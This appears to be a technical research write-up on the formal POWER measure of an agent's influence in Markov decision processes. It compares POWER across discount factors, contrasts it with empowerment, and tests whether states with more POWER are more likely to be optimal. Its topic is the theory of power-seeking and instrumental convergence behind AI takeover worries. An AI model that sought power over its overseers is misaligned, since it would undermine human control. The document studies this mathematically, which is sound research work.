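An agent that always stays at A has an expected average reward of 1/2. Alternating between A and B is better when B's reward is higher than A's, and it then adds half the difference. The expected amount by which B's reward exceeds A's, counting zero when it doesn't, is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Half of that is 1/12, and 1/2 + 1/12 gives the 7/12 for A. B has the same RSDs as A, so it has the same POWER.

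Start has one more option, Z. Let W be the larger of the average rewards from staying at A and from alternating. The reward at Z is uniform, so for any given W, the larger of W and that reward has expected value (1 + W²)/2. The expected value of W² is 19/48, of which 1/4 comes from the cases where A has the higher reward and 7/48 from the cases where B does. Averaging (1 + W²)/2 over W therefore gives 67/96.

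Some measures of an agent's influence have no limit as the time horizon grows. Information-theoretic empowerment, an older measure than POWER, is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world with discrete states, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. Turner and colleagues note that it can keep changing as n grows. For example, suppose an agent at H can go to P or Q, and must return to H from either. After an odd number of steps it can be at P or Q, so its empowerment at H is one bit. After an even number it can only be at H, so its empowerment is zero. H's POWER does have a limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], that limit is the average of the expected reward at H, 1/2, and the expected value of the larger reward at P or Q, 2/3,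 which is 7/12.

### Comparing states at γ = 1

In the table, each state has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 as any state the agent can reach from it. This holds in general. The 2020 paper proves that, in a deterministic environment with continuous IID rewards, if s can reach s′ then

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,1)\ge\mathrm{POWER}(s',1)$$

The inequality holds because an agent at s can walk to s′ and then act as it would have if it had started there, and the walk doesn't change its long-run average reward. The inequality is strict exactly when the agent can reach some cycle from s that it can't reach from s′.

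For the second part, suppose the agent loses access to a cycle by moving to s′. Then it can't reach any state in that cycle, since from any one of them it could follow the cycle to the rest. With continuous IID rewards, there is some chance that the lost cycle has a higher average reward than every cycle still available, and for those goals the agent does worse at s′. For the other goals it does no better, so its average over all goals is lower.

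The argument for the first part works for each reward function separately, so IID rewards aren't necessary. Turner proves in his thesis that the inequality holds for every bounded reward distribution, even with chance transitions, as long as the agent can make sure it eventually reaches s′. A possibility of getting there isn't enough. Suppose the agent has no choice at s, and a coin toss sends it either to a state with nine terminal successors or to a state with only one. With IID uniform rewards, POWER at s is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7, which is less than the POWER of 0.9 at the better state.

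No move in a deterministic environment can raise an agent's POWER at γ = 1, because every option it will have later is already available to it now. When outcomes are random, a lucky one can raise POWER, as from 0.7 to 0.9 in the example, but no action raises it on average. This follows from a lower bound on POWER that Turner and colleagues prove for every γ. The bound adds the lowest expected reward that any action gives at the next step, weighted by 1−γ, to the highest expected POWER that any action leads to, weighted by γ. At γ = 1 only the second term remains, so present POWER is at least as high as the expected POWER after any action. In this limit, an agent that "seeks power" is therefore only avoiding the loss of power, apart from any luck.

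The theorem about reaching states doesn't apply to A and Z, because neither can reach the other. A result in the later version of the paper covers such cases, as well as stochastic environments. If we can relabel states, by swapping some of them in pairs, so that every non-dominated RSD of s′ becomes an RSD of s, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ at γ = 1 for most bounded reward distributions, in the sense of the vote among permutations. Z's only RSD is all Z. Swapping the labels A and Z turns it into all A, which is one of A's RSDs, so the result applies with s = A and s′ = Z, and it agrees with the earlier vote between them.

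A state can have more RSDs than another without having the larger set in the sense required here. Suppose one state leads to three terminal states, and another leads to four separate two-state rings in which the agent can only go back and forth. The second state has more RSDs, but relabelling can't turn an RSD with all its weight on one state into one that splits its weight equally between two, so neither set is larger in the required sense. Which state has more POWER depends on the reward distribution, even if rewards are IID, so no theorem that holds for every IID distribution could rank them. With uniform rewards, the three terminal states give a POWER of 0.75 and the four rings give about 0.71. But if each state has a reward of 1 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise, the terminal states give about 0.030 and the rings about 0.039. A rare reward is more likely to turn up among eight states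 than among three, and this outweighs the fact that an agent in a ring usually collects it only half the time.

### An early choice and a late one

The two endpoint formulas can rank the same two states in opposite orders. Let Early be a state with nine successors, all of which lead to the same terminal state. Let Late be a state with one successor, from which the agent can go to any of nine terminal states. The agent chooses once among nine options in both cases, but the choice at Early is immediate and affects only one step, while the choice after Late follows a forced step and affects every step from then on.

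With IID uniform rewards, the POWER of each state is easy to find for any γ. The next step has weight 1−γ and all later steps together have weight γ. An agent at Early goes to the best of its nine successors, with an expected reward of 0.9, and then spends the rest of its time in a terminal state that it didn't choose, with an expected reward of 0.5. For an agent at Late, the two rewards come in the opposite order. Therefore

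$$\mathrm{POWER}(\text{Early},\gamma)=0.9(1-\gamma)+0.5\gamma=0.9-0.4\gamma$$

$$\mathrm{POWER}(\text{Late},\gamma)=0.5(1-\gamma)+0.9\gamma=0.5+0.4\gamma$$

| γ | POWER of Early | POWER of Late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Both rankings are correct, but they measure different kinds of control. At γ = 0, a state has high POWER if it gives the agent a good choice of what happens next, even if the agent then loses all control. At γ = 1, POWER depends on the agent's choice among the situations in which it could end up, no matter how long it must wait to make that choice. Adding another twenty forced steps before Late's terminal states, for example, wouldn't change its POWER at γ = 1. As γ rises, POWER depends less on control over the immediate future and more on control over the permanent outcome, so a claim that one state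 has more POWER than another is incomplete without a value of γ.

At γ = 1, Late has more POWER than Early under every bounded, continuous IID reward distribution, not only the uniform one. Early has one RSD and Late has nine, and swapping Early's terminal state with one of Late's turns Early's RSD into one of Late's, leaving eight others.

When γ is strictly between 0 and 1, POWER equals the mean reward only if the agent has a single visit distribution. This rule can fail at the endpoints. At γ = 1, an agent at Early has POWER 1/2, the same as an agent with no choices, even though it has nine visit distributions. An agent at Late also has POWER 1/2 at γ = 0, despite having more than one visit distribution. Turner conjectures that POWER equals the mean reward at γ = 0 only when the agent has a single distribution over next states, and at γ = 1 only when it has a single RSD.

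When rewards are continuous and IID, the expected rewards of any two different distributions over states have the same mean across goals and tie with probability zero. Each distribution is therefore better for some goals, so an agent that can choose between them does better on average than an agent with only one. The same argument works for next-step distributions and for RSDs.

### Why POWER flattens near one

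At γ = 1, A and B have exactly the same POWER, although the agent has a choice at A and none at B. The agent can always get from one to the other, so the difference between them is temporary, and temporary differences have no effect on a long-run average. Turner and colleagues prove a bound that describes how such differences fade. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can move between s and s′ in one step, with certainty, in either direction. Then

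$$\left|\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)-\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\right|\le(1-\gamma)(c-b)$$

To see why, let s be the state with more POWER. An agent at s′ can move to s in one step, collect the reward there, which is at least b and has weight 1−γ, and then act as an agent at s would, which has weight γ. The POWER of s′ is therefore at least (1−γ)b plus γ times the POWER of s. The gap between the two states is then at most (1−γ)(POWER of s − b), which is at most (1−γ)(c−b) because no state's POWER exceeds c.

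The 2020 version had a weaker bound of (1−γ)/γ for rewards between 0 and 1. This bound adds no restriction when γ is 1/2 or less, because two POWER values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

We can compare the later bound with the exact values for A and B under IID uniform rewards. If the agent alternates from A, B's share of the discounted time from the next step onwards is 1/(1+γ). Alternating adds that share of B's excess reward over A (zero if A's reward is higher). The expected excess is 1/6, so A's POWER is 1/2 + 1/(6(1+γ)). From B the agent must first go to A, so B's POWER is (1−γ)/2 plus γ times A's POWER, or 1/2 + γ/(6(1+γ)).

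| γ | POWER of A | POWER of B | Gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.579 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The bound is loose here, mostly because it allows for the worst possible reward on arrival at the better state. With IID uniform rewards, the expected reward there is 1/2, so the gap in POWER is at most (1−γ) times the amount by which the better state's POWER exceeds 1/2. For A and B, the gap equals this limit because an agent at B can only go to A.

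If the agent needs up to k steps to get from one state to the other, the same argument gives a bound of (1−γᵏ)(c−b). For k = 100 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.63 of the reward range, which allows large differences. The flattening still happens, but only when γ is much closer to 1, so how close γ must be depends on the environment.

An MDP is called communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other with positive probability. Turner proves that in such an MDP all states have the same POWER at γ = 1, whatever the bounded reward distribution. Positive probability is enough here because the agent can keep trying. If it has a 1% chance of reaching a state and a failed attempt never closes off the route for good, it will eventually get there with probability 1. Positive probability wasn't enough in the coin-toss example because an agent that landed in the wrong state couldn't try again.

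At γ = 1, only a loss that the agent can't be sure of undoing reduces POWER. A robot that can always get back to its charger has no more POWER in the limit with a full battery than with a nearly empty one, even if charging takes a week. Falling down a shaft with no way out reduces its POWER if that puts something it might have wanted permanently out of reach. For the same reason, a gain that the robot could always have made later doesn't increase its POWER. This is a reasonable way to measure the prospects of an agent with unlimited time and patience, but a poor way to measure what the robot can do in a short time.

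Although A and B have equal POWER at γ = 1, an agent waiting for a random task would still do better to wait at A. Before normalization, A's average optimal value exceeds B's by γ/(6(1+γ)), which approaches 1/12 of a unit of reward per task as γ approaches 1. The difference disappears from POWER only because the definition multiplies it by (1−γ)/γ, which goes to zero. Using a γ below 1, or comparing the average optimal values directly, makes temporary advantages like this one count.

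## Comparing states at intermediate discount factors

The values of POWER at γ = 0 and γ = 1 don't determine its values in between. Suppose an agent takes one forced step, then chooses among nine states that all lead to the same terminal state. With IID uniform rewards, its POWER is 1/2 at both ends, the same as if it never had a choice, because the choice comes too late to affect the next step and doesn't change the terminal state. But at γ = 1/2, its POWER is 0.6. To compare two states, we therefore need each state's whole curve of POWER against γ.

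### Curves from counting reachable states

For some states, the curve depends only on how many states the agent could be in after each number of steps. In a deterministic environment, let Reach(s,t) be the set of states that the agent can be in exactly t steps after starting at s. In the 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues call s time-uniform if, for every t of at least 1, the states in Reach(s,t) either all have the same successors or are all terminal. If rewards are IID draws from X, then

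$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{largest of }|\mathrm{Reach}(s,t)|\text{ draws from }X\right]$$

From a time-uniform state, moving to the highest-reward state now never removes any of the agent's later options. An optimal agent therefore gets the highest reward in Reach(s,t) at every step t, and that step has weight (1−γ)γ^(t−1).

In the opening example, the agent can be in one state after one step, nine after two steps, and one at every later step. The weights are 1−γ, (1−γ)γ and γ², so POWER is 0.5(1−γ) + 0.9(1−γ)γ + 0.5γ², which simplifies to 0.5 + 0.4γ(1−γ). It peaks at 0.6 when γ = 1/2. Early and Late are also time-uniform, which made their curves easy to calculate.

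Most states aren't time-uniform. From a state called Free, the agent can go to either of two middle states, and from each of those to either of the same two terminal states. A state called Locked also leads to two middle states, but each of these leads to a different single terminal state, so the agent's first choice determines which terminal state it reaches.

From either Free or Locked, an agent can reach two states at each step. Free is time-uniform and has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. At Locked, the agent chooses between two packages, each with a middle reward of weight 1−γ and a final reward of weight γ. At γ = 0 and γ = 1, only one reward in each package counts, so POWER is again 2/3. At γ = 1/2, each package is worth the average of two uniform rewards, and POWER falls to 37/60, or about 0.617. Locked has lower POWER at intermediate γ because the agent cares about both rewards but can't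 choose them separately.

For states like Locked, the formula gives an upper bound. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds it in a deterministic environment with IID rewards, since no agent can earn more at step t than the best state in Reach(s,t) gives. State A in the small MDP also falls short of its bound, which is 2/3 at every γ. Its POWER drops from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises, because the agent can't stay at B.

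The bound is useful because it requires only counting, not finding optimal policies. *Summary of the sequence*, an overview of a series of experiments with POWER, uses a 3×3 grid as its first example. If the agent can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right, then from a corner it can reach 3, 6, 8 and then all 9 cells after one, two, three and four steps. With uniform rewards, the corner's POWER at γ = 0.5 is therefore at most about 0.813. An agent in the centre can go to the best of five cells, counting its own, and stay there, so its POWER is at least 5/6, or about 0.833, at every γ. The centre therefore has more POWER than the corner at γ = 0.5, and the same two bounds show this for every γ up to about 0.63.

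### Delay

We can handle a forced step exactly. If s has only one successor s′, the next reward has weight 1−γ and everything after it has weight γ, so POWER at s is 1−γ times the expected reward at s′ plus γ times the POWER of s′. Repeating this for k forced steps, with IID rewards of mean m, gives the delay rule that Turner and colleagues prove:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s_0,\gamma)=(1-\gamma^k)\,m+\gamma^k\,\mathrm{POWER}(s_k,\gamma)$$

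Here $s_k$ is the state at the end of the forced steps, and it needn't be time-uniform. The delay moves POWER towards the mean reward because the agent cannot influence the reward it collects during those steps.

Suppose rewards are uniform and the agent can go from the state at the end to any of nine terminal states. The state at the end then has a POWER of 0.9, and the state at the beginning has a POWER of 0.5 + 0.4γᵏ.

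| γ | 2 forced steps | 20 forced steps | 200 forced steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.827 | 0.554 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.892 | 0.827 |

All of these entries approach 0.9 as γ approaches 1, but at very different rates. A discount factor of 0.99 is effectively close to 1 for an agent two steps from its choice, but not for one 200 steps away. A delay of about 0.69/(1−γ) steps halves the extra POWER, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. To judge whether the results for γ = 1 are a good approximation, one can compare this number with the longest delay that matters in the environment.

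The length of a step matters for the same reason. If a modeller splits each step into ten, an agent that discounts by 0.9 per old step discounts by about 0.99 per new step, even though its attitude to time hasn't changed.

### Curves that cross

Whether a small choice now gives more POWER than a larger choice later can depend on γ. In an example from the 2020 version, one state has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4 and another has 2/3 at every γ. A state has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4 if the agent must take one forced step and can then go to any of three terminal states, because 0.5(1−γ) + 0.75γ = 1/2 + γ/4. It has a POWER of 2/3 if the agent can go straight to either of two terminal states.

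The curves meet where γ/4 = 1/6, at γ = 2/3. The immediate choice between two states gives more POWER below that value, and the delayed choice among three gives more above it. A longer delay moves the crossing to a higher γ. With k forced steps, the curves meet where γᵏ = 2/3, so γ ≈ 0.960 for ten steps and γ ≈ 0.996 for a hundred.

The crossing point also depends on the reward distribution. If each state's reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the original curves cross at γ = 1/(2−p), which is just above 1/2 for p = 1/100 and about 0.91 for p = 9/10. When rewards are rare, a third chance of finding one helps nearly as much as the second, so even a fairly impatient agent gains from waiting for it. When rewards are common, two chances are usually enough to find one, so the agent must be more patient to gain from waiting for a third.

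### Curves that keep their order

Some pairs of states can be ordered by POWER without knowing γ, at least under IID rewards. Let C and D be another pair of states like A and B, except that the agent can also stay at D. An agent at A can stay there or alternate between A and B. An agent at C can stay there, alternate between C and D, or move to D and stay. If we relabel A as C and B as D, every visit distribution available from A is also available from C. Turner and colleagues prove that a state whose options contain a copy of another's in this way, after swapping labels in pairs, has at least as much POWER at every γ from 0 to 1, for most bounded reward distributions.

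"Most" is again counted over the permuted distributions. The proof is like the one for A and Z, except that it swaps the rewards of A and C and also those of B and D. This works at every γ because relabelling changes which states the agent visits but not when it visits them.

Under IID rewards, the comparison involves only one reward distribution, so C's POWER is never lower than A's. With uniform rewards, C's POWER is 2/3 at every γ. A's POWER is also 2/3 at γ = 0, but it falls as γ increases, and the gap reaches 1/12 at γ = 1.

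For a single distribution that isn't IID, the two curves can still cross. Suppose the rewards are fixed at 0 for A, 1 for B, and 0.8 for both C and D. The best policy from A alternates between B and A. B gets a share 1/(1+γ) of the discounted time from the next step onwards, so A's POWER is 1/(1+γ). C's POWER is 0.8, so A has more POWER than C when γ is below 1/4 and less when γ is above it. After the swap, C has a POWER of 1 and A has 0.8 for every γ.

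The theorem doesn't cover the pair that crossed at 2/3, because one agent reaches its terminal state after one step and the other after two, and no relabelling can change that timing. We can still compare the two states at γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the timing doesn't matter. At γ = 0, the state with two possible next states has more POWER than the state with one. At γ = 1, the order reverses, because the second state can reach three terminal states and the first only two. Since POWER changes continuously with γ, the curves must meet somewhere between 0 and 1 under every bounded, continuous IID distribution, though where they meet depends on the rewards.

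### Choosing a discount factor

If the question concerns a particular agent whose discount factor is known, that is the γ to use. For a hypothetical or future agent, nobody may know it. According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), researchers had usually discounted at a constant rate for practical reasons, and nobody had established that a constant rate suits preferences in general.

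Pitis gives an example of values that no three-state MDP with a fixed γ can reproduce. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns values to four routes that mix staying and jumping. If one uses γ = 0.9 and chooses the rewards to fit the high path and the four mixed routes, the low path is worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

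Pitis derives a discount factor from seven axioms about rational choice. This discount factor can vary with the state and action, and can exceed 1 for a while as long as there is discounting in the long run. POWER uses the same γ for every state, action and goal, so it leaves out some preferences that satisfy these axioms.

This may be less damaging than it sounds, because POWER uses only optimal values. Pitis also shows that there is a unique MDP with a fixed γ below 1 whose optimal values match the true utility of the optimal policy, but the rewards in that MDP depend on γ. A POWER curve holds the reward distribution fixed while γ varies, so different points on it describe agents with different preferences, and no value of γ is a neutral choice.

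When γ is uncertain, it is better to show the curves, mark where they cross and say which values of γ seem plausible. A single average over γ can hide that the states' ranking changes with γ. If γ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, Early and Late both average 0.70, although a different state is far ahead at each value. A reader also needs to know the length of a time step, the encoding and the reward distribution.

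### Caring about the future and seeing it

*Summary of the sequence* describes POWER as the value of a state to an agent with "planning horizon" γ. This shorthand can suggest that an agent with a low γ can't see far ahead. In an online discussion, Turner distinguished how much an agent cares about later rewards from how far ahead it can plan. In the theorems, γ determines only how much the agent cares about later rewards, and the agent always finds the optimal policy for that γ. An agent with γ = 0.1 takes everything that will happen in the next thousand steps into account, but gives almost all of it negligible weight. A different agent might care a great deal about distant rewards but be able to plan only k steps ahead.

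For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork between two corridors, each 20 steps long. One leads to a choice of nine terminal states and the other to a single terminal state. Rewards are IID uniform and γ is very close to 1. An optimal agent compares all ten terminal states before choosing a corridor, and expects an average reward of about 10/11, or 0.91. An agent that sees only five steps ahead cannot tell which corridor has the better ending. If it chooses by the rewards it can see, it is equally likely to take either corridor and expects about 0.7.

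A lower γ wouldn't describe this agent correctly, because it cares about the ending as much as the optimal agent does. A rough estimate of POWER would still help the agent. If it knew which corridor led to more POWER, it would always take that one and expect about 0.9. Turner agreed in the same discussion that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent with limited look-ahead.

### Empowerment over a single step

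Empowerment measures, in bits, how much the agent's actions can influence the state n steps later. It uses the horizon n instead of a discount factor, and it doesn't use rewards. For n = 1, it is closely related to POWER at γ = 0. If the agent can move with certainty to any of m states, its one-step empowerment is log₂ m and its POWER at γ = 0 is m/(m+1) under IID uniform rewards. Both increase with m, so they rank states in the same order.

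The connection is looser when outcomes are random. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proves an upper bound on empowerment for a single choice among actions with random outcomes. The bound is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over outcomes, where each outcome contributes the highest probability that any action gives it.

The sum has a simple meaning in terms of POWER. Suppose the goal is to reach one outcome, picked at random from N, with a reward of 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others. The agent then picks the action most likely to produce it, so its POWER at γ = 0 is the sum divided by N. The inequality therefore becomes

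$$\text{one-step empowerment}(s)\le\log_2\left(N\cdot\mathrm{POWER}(s,0)\right)$$

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares the two measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states, and with eight actions and five outcomes at every state. In place of the sum itself, it uses a score that rises and falls with the same sum in this setting. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between this score and empowerment was 0.58, so the two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. They disagreed on the rest even though every outcome was a possible goal and the agent had only one step to take.

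### Empowerment over many steps

Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and does not depend on the agent's γ. The value can also oscillate with n, as it does at H, where the agent is forced to return every second step. Empowerment researchers generally treat the horizon as part of the definition. For instance, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines empowerment for observations at a chosen future time T.

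Adding up the empowerment at every horizon, with less weight on longer ones, doesn't distinguish Free from Locked. From either state, the agent can reach two states after one step and two terminal states after that, so empowerment is one bit at every horizon and any weighted sum is the same for both. Choosing one policy to maximize the whole sum doesn't help, because choosing at random is best in both cases. Turner and colleagues used a similar pair of environments in an appendix to argue that such a sum isn't enough. The two states differ because only an agent at Free can choose its middle and final states separately. POWER reflects this difference at γ = 1/2, where it is 0.667 for Free and 0.617 for Locked.

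Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, use such a sum to solve a different problem. In their deterministic gridworld, empowerment at a horizon of 32 steps was almost the same everywhere, because the agent could reach most cells from any starting point. Their "discounted empowerment" gives longer horizons less weight through a factor λ, which they say is not equivalent to the γ of reinforcement learning. This preserves local differences, but Free and Locked still have equal values. The flattening is not a reason to prefer POWER, which also becomes equal across such a grid as γ approaches 1.

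A better answer to the appendix is to measure the agent's influence on the whole path instead of on one later state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) mentions this generalization, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version in which the agent can also respond to what it observes along the way. In a deterministic environment, this measure equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different paths the agent can produce. Locked has two paths and Free has four, so Locked scores one bit and Free scores two. The oscillation at H also disappears, because each new choice adds a bit and the forced return subtracts nothing.

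Path empowerment and POWER can differ greatly over long periods. After seven steps, an agent at H has made four binary choices and has four bits of path empowerment. An agent at Late chooses once among nine terminal states, so it never gets more than log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. H's total keeps growing, and path empowerment per step approaches half a bit at H and zero at Late. But at γ = 1, with IID uniform rewards, Late has more POWER than H, 0.9 compared with 7/12. This is because path empowerment counts Late's choice only once, while POWER counts the reward of the chosen state at every later step.

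### Control that serves no goal

Empowerment can also be high when the agent's influence is useless to it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three time steps, assisted by a robot that can follow either of two policies. Under the first policy, the person can't reach any goal but can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, which gives eight options per step, or nine bits over the three steps. Under the second, the switches don't respond and the person can reach any of the goals. This gives 13 possible paths (four goals with three arrival times each, and never arriving), or about 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the first policy.

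POWER with IID uniform rewards has the same problem. The seven switches have 128 arrangements, and the person can reach any of them and leave it in place, so POWER at γ = 1 is 128/129. In the useful version, the person can settle in only five states, the start and the four goals, so POWER is 5/6. If the reward distribution instead gives 1 to one of the four goals at random and 0 to everything else, POWER is 0 with the switches and 1 with the goals. Somebody has to specify what matters by choosing the reward distribution, and empowerment requires a similar choice. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control.

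*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) criticizes POWER for needing a distribution over rewards and for mixing control with luck. A state where the agent receives high reward whatever it does has high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing there. Empowerment avoids both problems, but it doesn't measure how much a person can still achieve by their own standards.

The point about luck is right for reward distributions in general. For example, Z has the maximum POWER of 1 when the distribution always rewards Z. The point doesn't apply to IID rewards, under which any state without choices has a POWER equal to the mean reward. For other distributions, one could subtract from POWER the highest average the agent could get by committing to a policy before learning its goal. The difference is the gain from fitting its behaviour to the goal, which is zero wherever the agent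 has no choice. This gain would still depend on the reward distribution, because the value of a choice depends on what the agent might want.

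## Checking whether more POWER means more likely to be optimal

When optimal agents can choose between two states, most of them may not go to the one with more POWER, even if rewards are IID. POWER measures how well agents with various goals would do from a state, on average, rather than how many of them would choose to go there.

### Two ways to compare actions

The optimality probability of an action a at state s is the probability that a randomly drawn goal makes that action optimal:

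$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)=\Pr_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(\text{some optimal policy for }R\text{ at }\gamma\text{ takes }a\text{ at }s\right)$$

An action that ties for best counts as optimal, so the actions' probabilities of being optimal at one state can sum to more than 1. With continuous IID rewards, a deterministic environment and γ strictly between 0 and 1, actions that lead to different states tie with probability zero.

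The case γ = 1 has to be defined by a limit, as it was for POWER. For any one goal, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as γ rises, a result that goes back to David Blackwell. The policies that remain optimal after the last change count as optimal at γ = 1. The last change comes at different values of γ for different goals. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which, however close γ is to 1, the set of optimal policies for some goals changes again before γ reaches 1.

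They also define what it means for an action to seek POWER. At state s, action a seeks at least as much POWER as action a′ if it leads to at least as much POWER on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\right]\ge\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a')}\left[\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\right]$$

Whether an action is POWER-seeking depends on where it leads, not on the agent's motive. An agent that enters a room because it likes the room has still taken the more POWER-seeking action if that room offers more POWER than the one next door.

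### The reward on arrival

An optimal agent compares the optimal values of the possible next states, which include the reward in each state. POWER leaves that reward out, which is reasonable for an agent already in the state because it can't control whether it gets the reward. But an agent deciding whether to enter the state can.

Suppose an agent can go either to Z, a terminal state, or to Many, which leads to a choice of nine other terminal states. With IID uniform rewards, Many has a POWER of 0.9 and Z has a POWER of 0.5, whatever γ is. But at γ = 0, the agent ignores the rewards of the nine states beyond Many and goes to whichever of Z and Many has the higher reward, so each is optimal with probability 1/2.

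For this pair we can find the optimality probability at every γ. Multiply all returns from the next step onwards by 1−γ, so that they become weighted averages. Going to Z is then worth the reward at Z. Going to Many is worth 1−γ times the reward there plus γ times the best of the nine final rewards, which is some number between 0 and 1. The reward at Z is uniform and independent of that number, so the chance that it falls below the number is the number itself. Averaging over goals gives

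$$\mathbb{P}(\text{go to Many})=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\gamma\,\mathrm{POWER}(\text{Many},\gamma)=0.5+0.4\gamma$$

The probability is 0.54 at γ = 0.1, 0.86 at γ = 0.9 and 0.9 at γ = 1, while the difference in POWER stays at 0.4 throughout. The first equality holds for any other state in place of Many, provided the agent can't get from it to Z. (It is a coincidence of uniform rewards and a single terminal rival that optimality probability equals POWER at γ = 1. If the rival led to two terminal states, going to Many would be optimal with probability 9/11, or about 0.82.)

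More generally, if the agent can move with certainty to any of n different states and rewards are continuous and IID, each move is optimal with probability 1/n at γ = 0. In the 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues therefore say that there is no instrumental convergence at γ = 0.

When rewards aren't IID, the reward on arrival can make the successor with less POWER more likely to be optimal. Suppose one successor always has a reward of 1 and leads to a terminal state that always has 0, while the other has a reward of 0 and leads to a terminal state that always has 1. The first has a POWER of 0 and the second has a POWER of 1 at every γ. But going to the first yields a return of 1 and going to the second yields γ/(1−γ), so every optimal agent goes to the first when γ is below 1/2.

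### Detours

Timing doesn't explain every failure, since Turner and colleagues give a counterexample at γ = 1. They warn against assuming that optimal policies seek POWER by definition. In their example, rewards are IID uniform, and an agent can move to a state with POWER 3/4 or to one with POWER 2/3. Moving to the state with more POWER is optimal with probability 1/3, and moving to the other is optimal with probability 2/3.

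A small graph gives the same numbers. The agent can go from $s_1$ to $s_2$ or $s_3$, from $s_2$ to $s_3$, and from $s_3$ to $s_4$. It can also stay at $s_2$, $s_3$ or $s_4$, but it has no other moves. The rewards at these three states are $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$.

An agent at $s_3$ settles either there or at $s_4$, so $s_3$ has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. An agent at $s_2$ can stay, which is worth $r_2$, or it can move on to $s_3$, which is worth

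$$W=r_3+\gamma\max(r_4-r_3,\,0)$$

because it receives $r_3$ first and then the better of $r_3$ and $r_4$ with weight γ. The POWER of $s_2$ is the expected value of the larger of $r_2$ and W. Since $r_2$ is uniform, this is (1 + W²)/2 averaged over W. The expected value of W² is 1/3 + γ/12 + γ²/12, so

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s_2,\gamma)=\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{24}+\frac{\gamma^2}{24}$$

At $s_1$, an agent that goes straight to $s_3$ gets a weighted average equal to W. If $r_2$ is higher than W, the agent does better by going to $s_2$ and staying. If W is higher, an agent that goes to $s_2$ can do no better than continue to $s_3$, arriving a step later than if it had gone there directly. Going to $s_2$ is therefore optimal only when $r_2$ is at least W. The probability of this is 1 minus the expected value of W, or 1/2 − γ/6.

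| γ | POWER of $s_2$ | POWER of $s_3$ | Going to $s_2$ is optimal | Going to $s_3$ is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 0.738 | 0.667 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

As γ rises, $s_2$ gains POWER, but moving there becomes less likely to be optimal. Both changes happen because $s_4$ matters more to a patient agent. Being able to reach $s_4$ adds to the POWER of $s_2$, but an agent at $s_1$ that wants to be at $s_4$ has a quicker route than going through $s_2$. Turner and colleagues explain in the 2020 version that optimality probability depends on where the agent starts, while the POWER of a later state doesn't.

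In a more extreme example, an agent chooses among ten states and can stay in any of them. Nine are terminal, and from the tenth, Hub, it can also go to each of the other nine. Hub has a POWER of 10/11 and the others have 1/2. Yet an agent that prefers one of the nine goes straight there, so under continuous IID rewards Hub is optimal with probability 1/10, the same as each of the others.

These results don't depend on the rewards being uniform. At γ = 1, $s_2$ has at least as much POWER as $s_3$ under every bounded distribution, because the agent can get from $s_2$ to $s_3$. But under every continuous IID distribution, going to $s_2$ is optimal only if $r_2$ is the highest of three rewards, which has probability 1/3. Turner and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that an action can seek more POWER for most distributions without being more likely to be optimal for most distributions.

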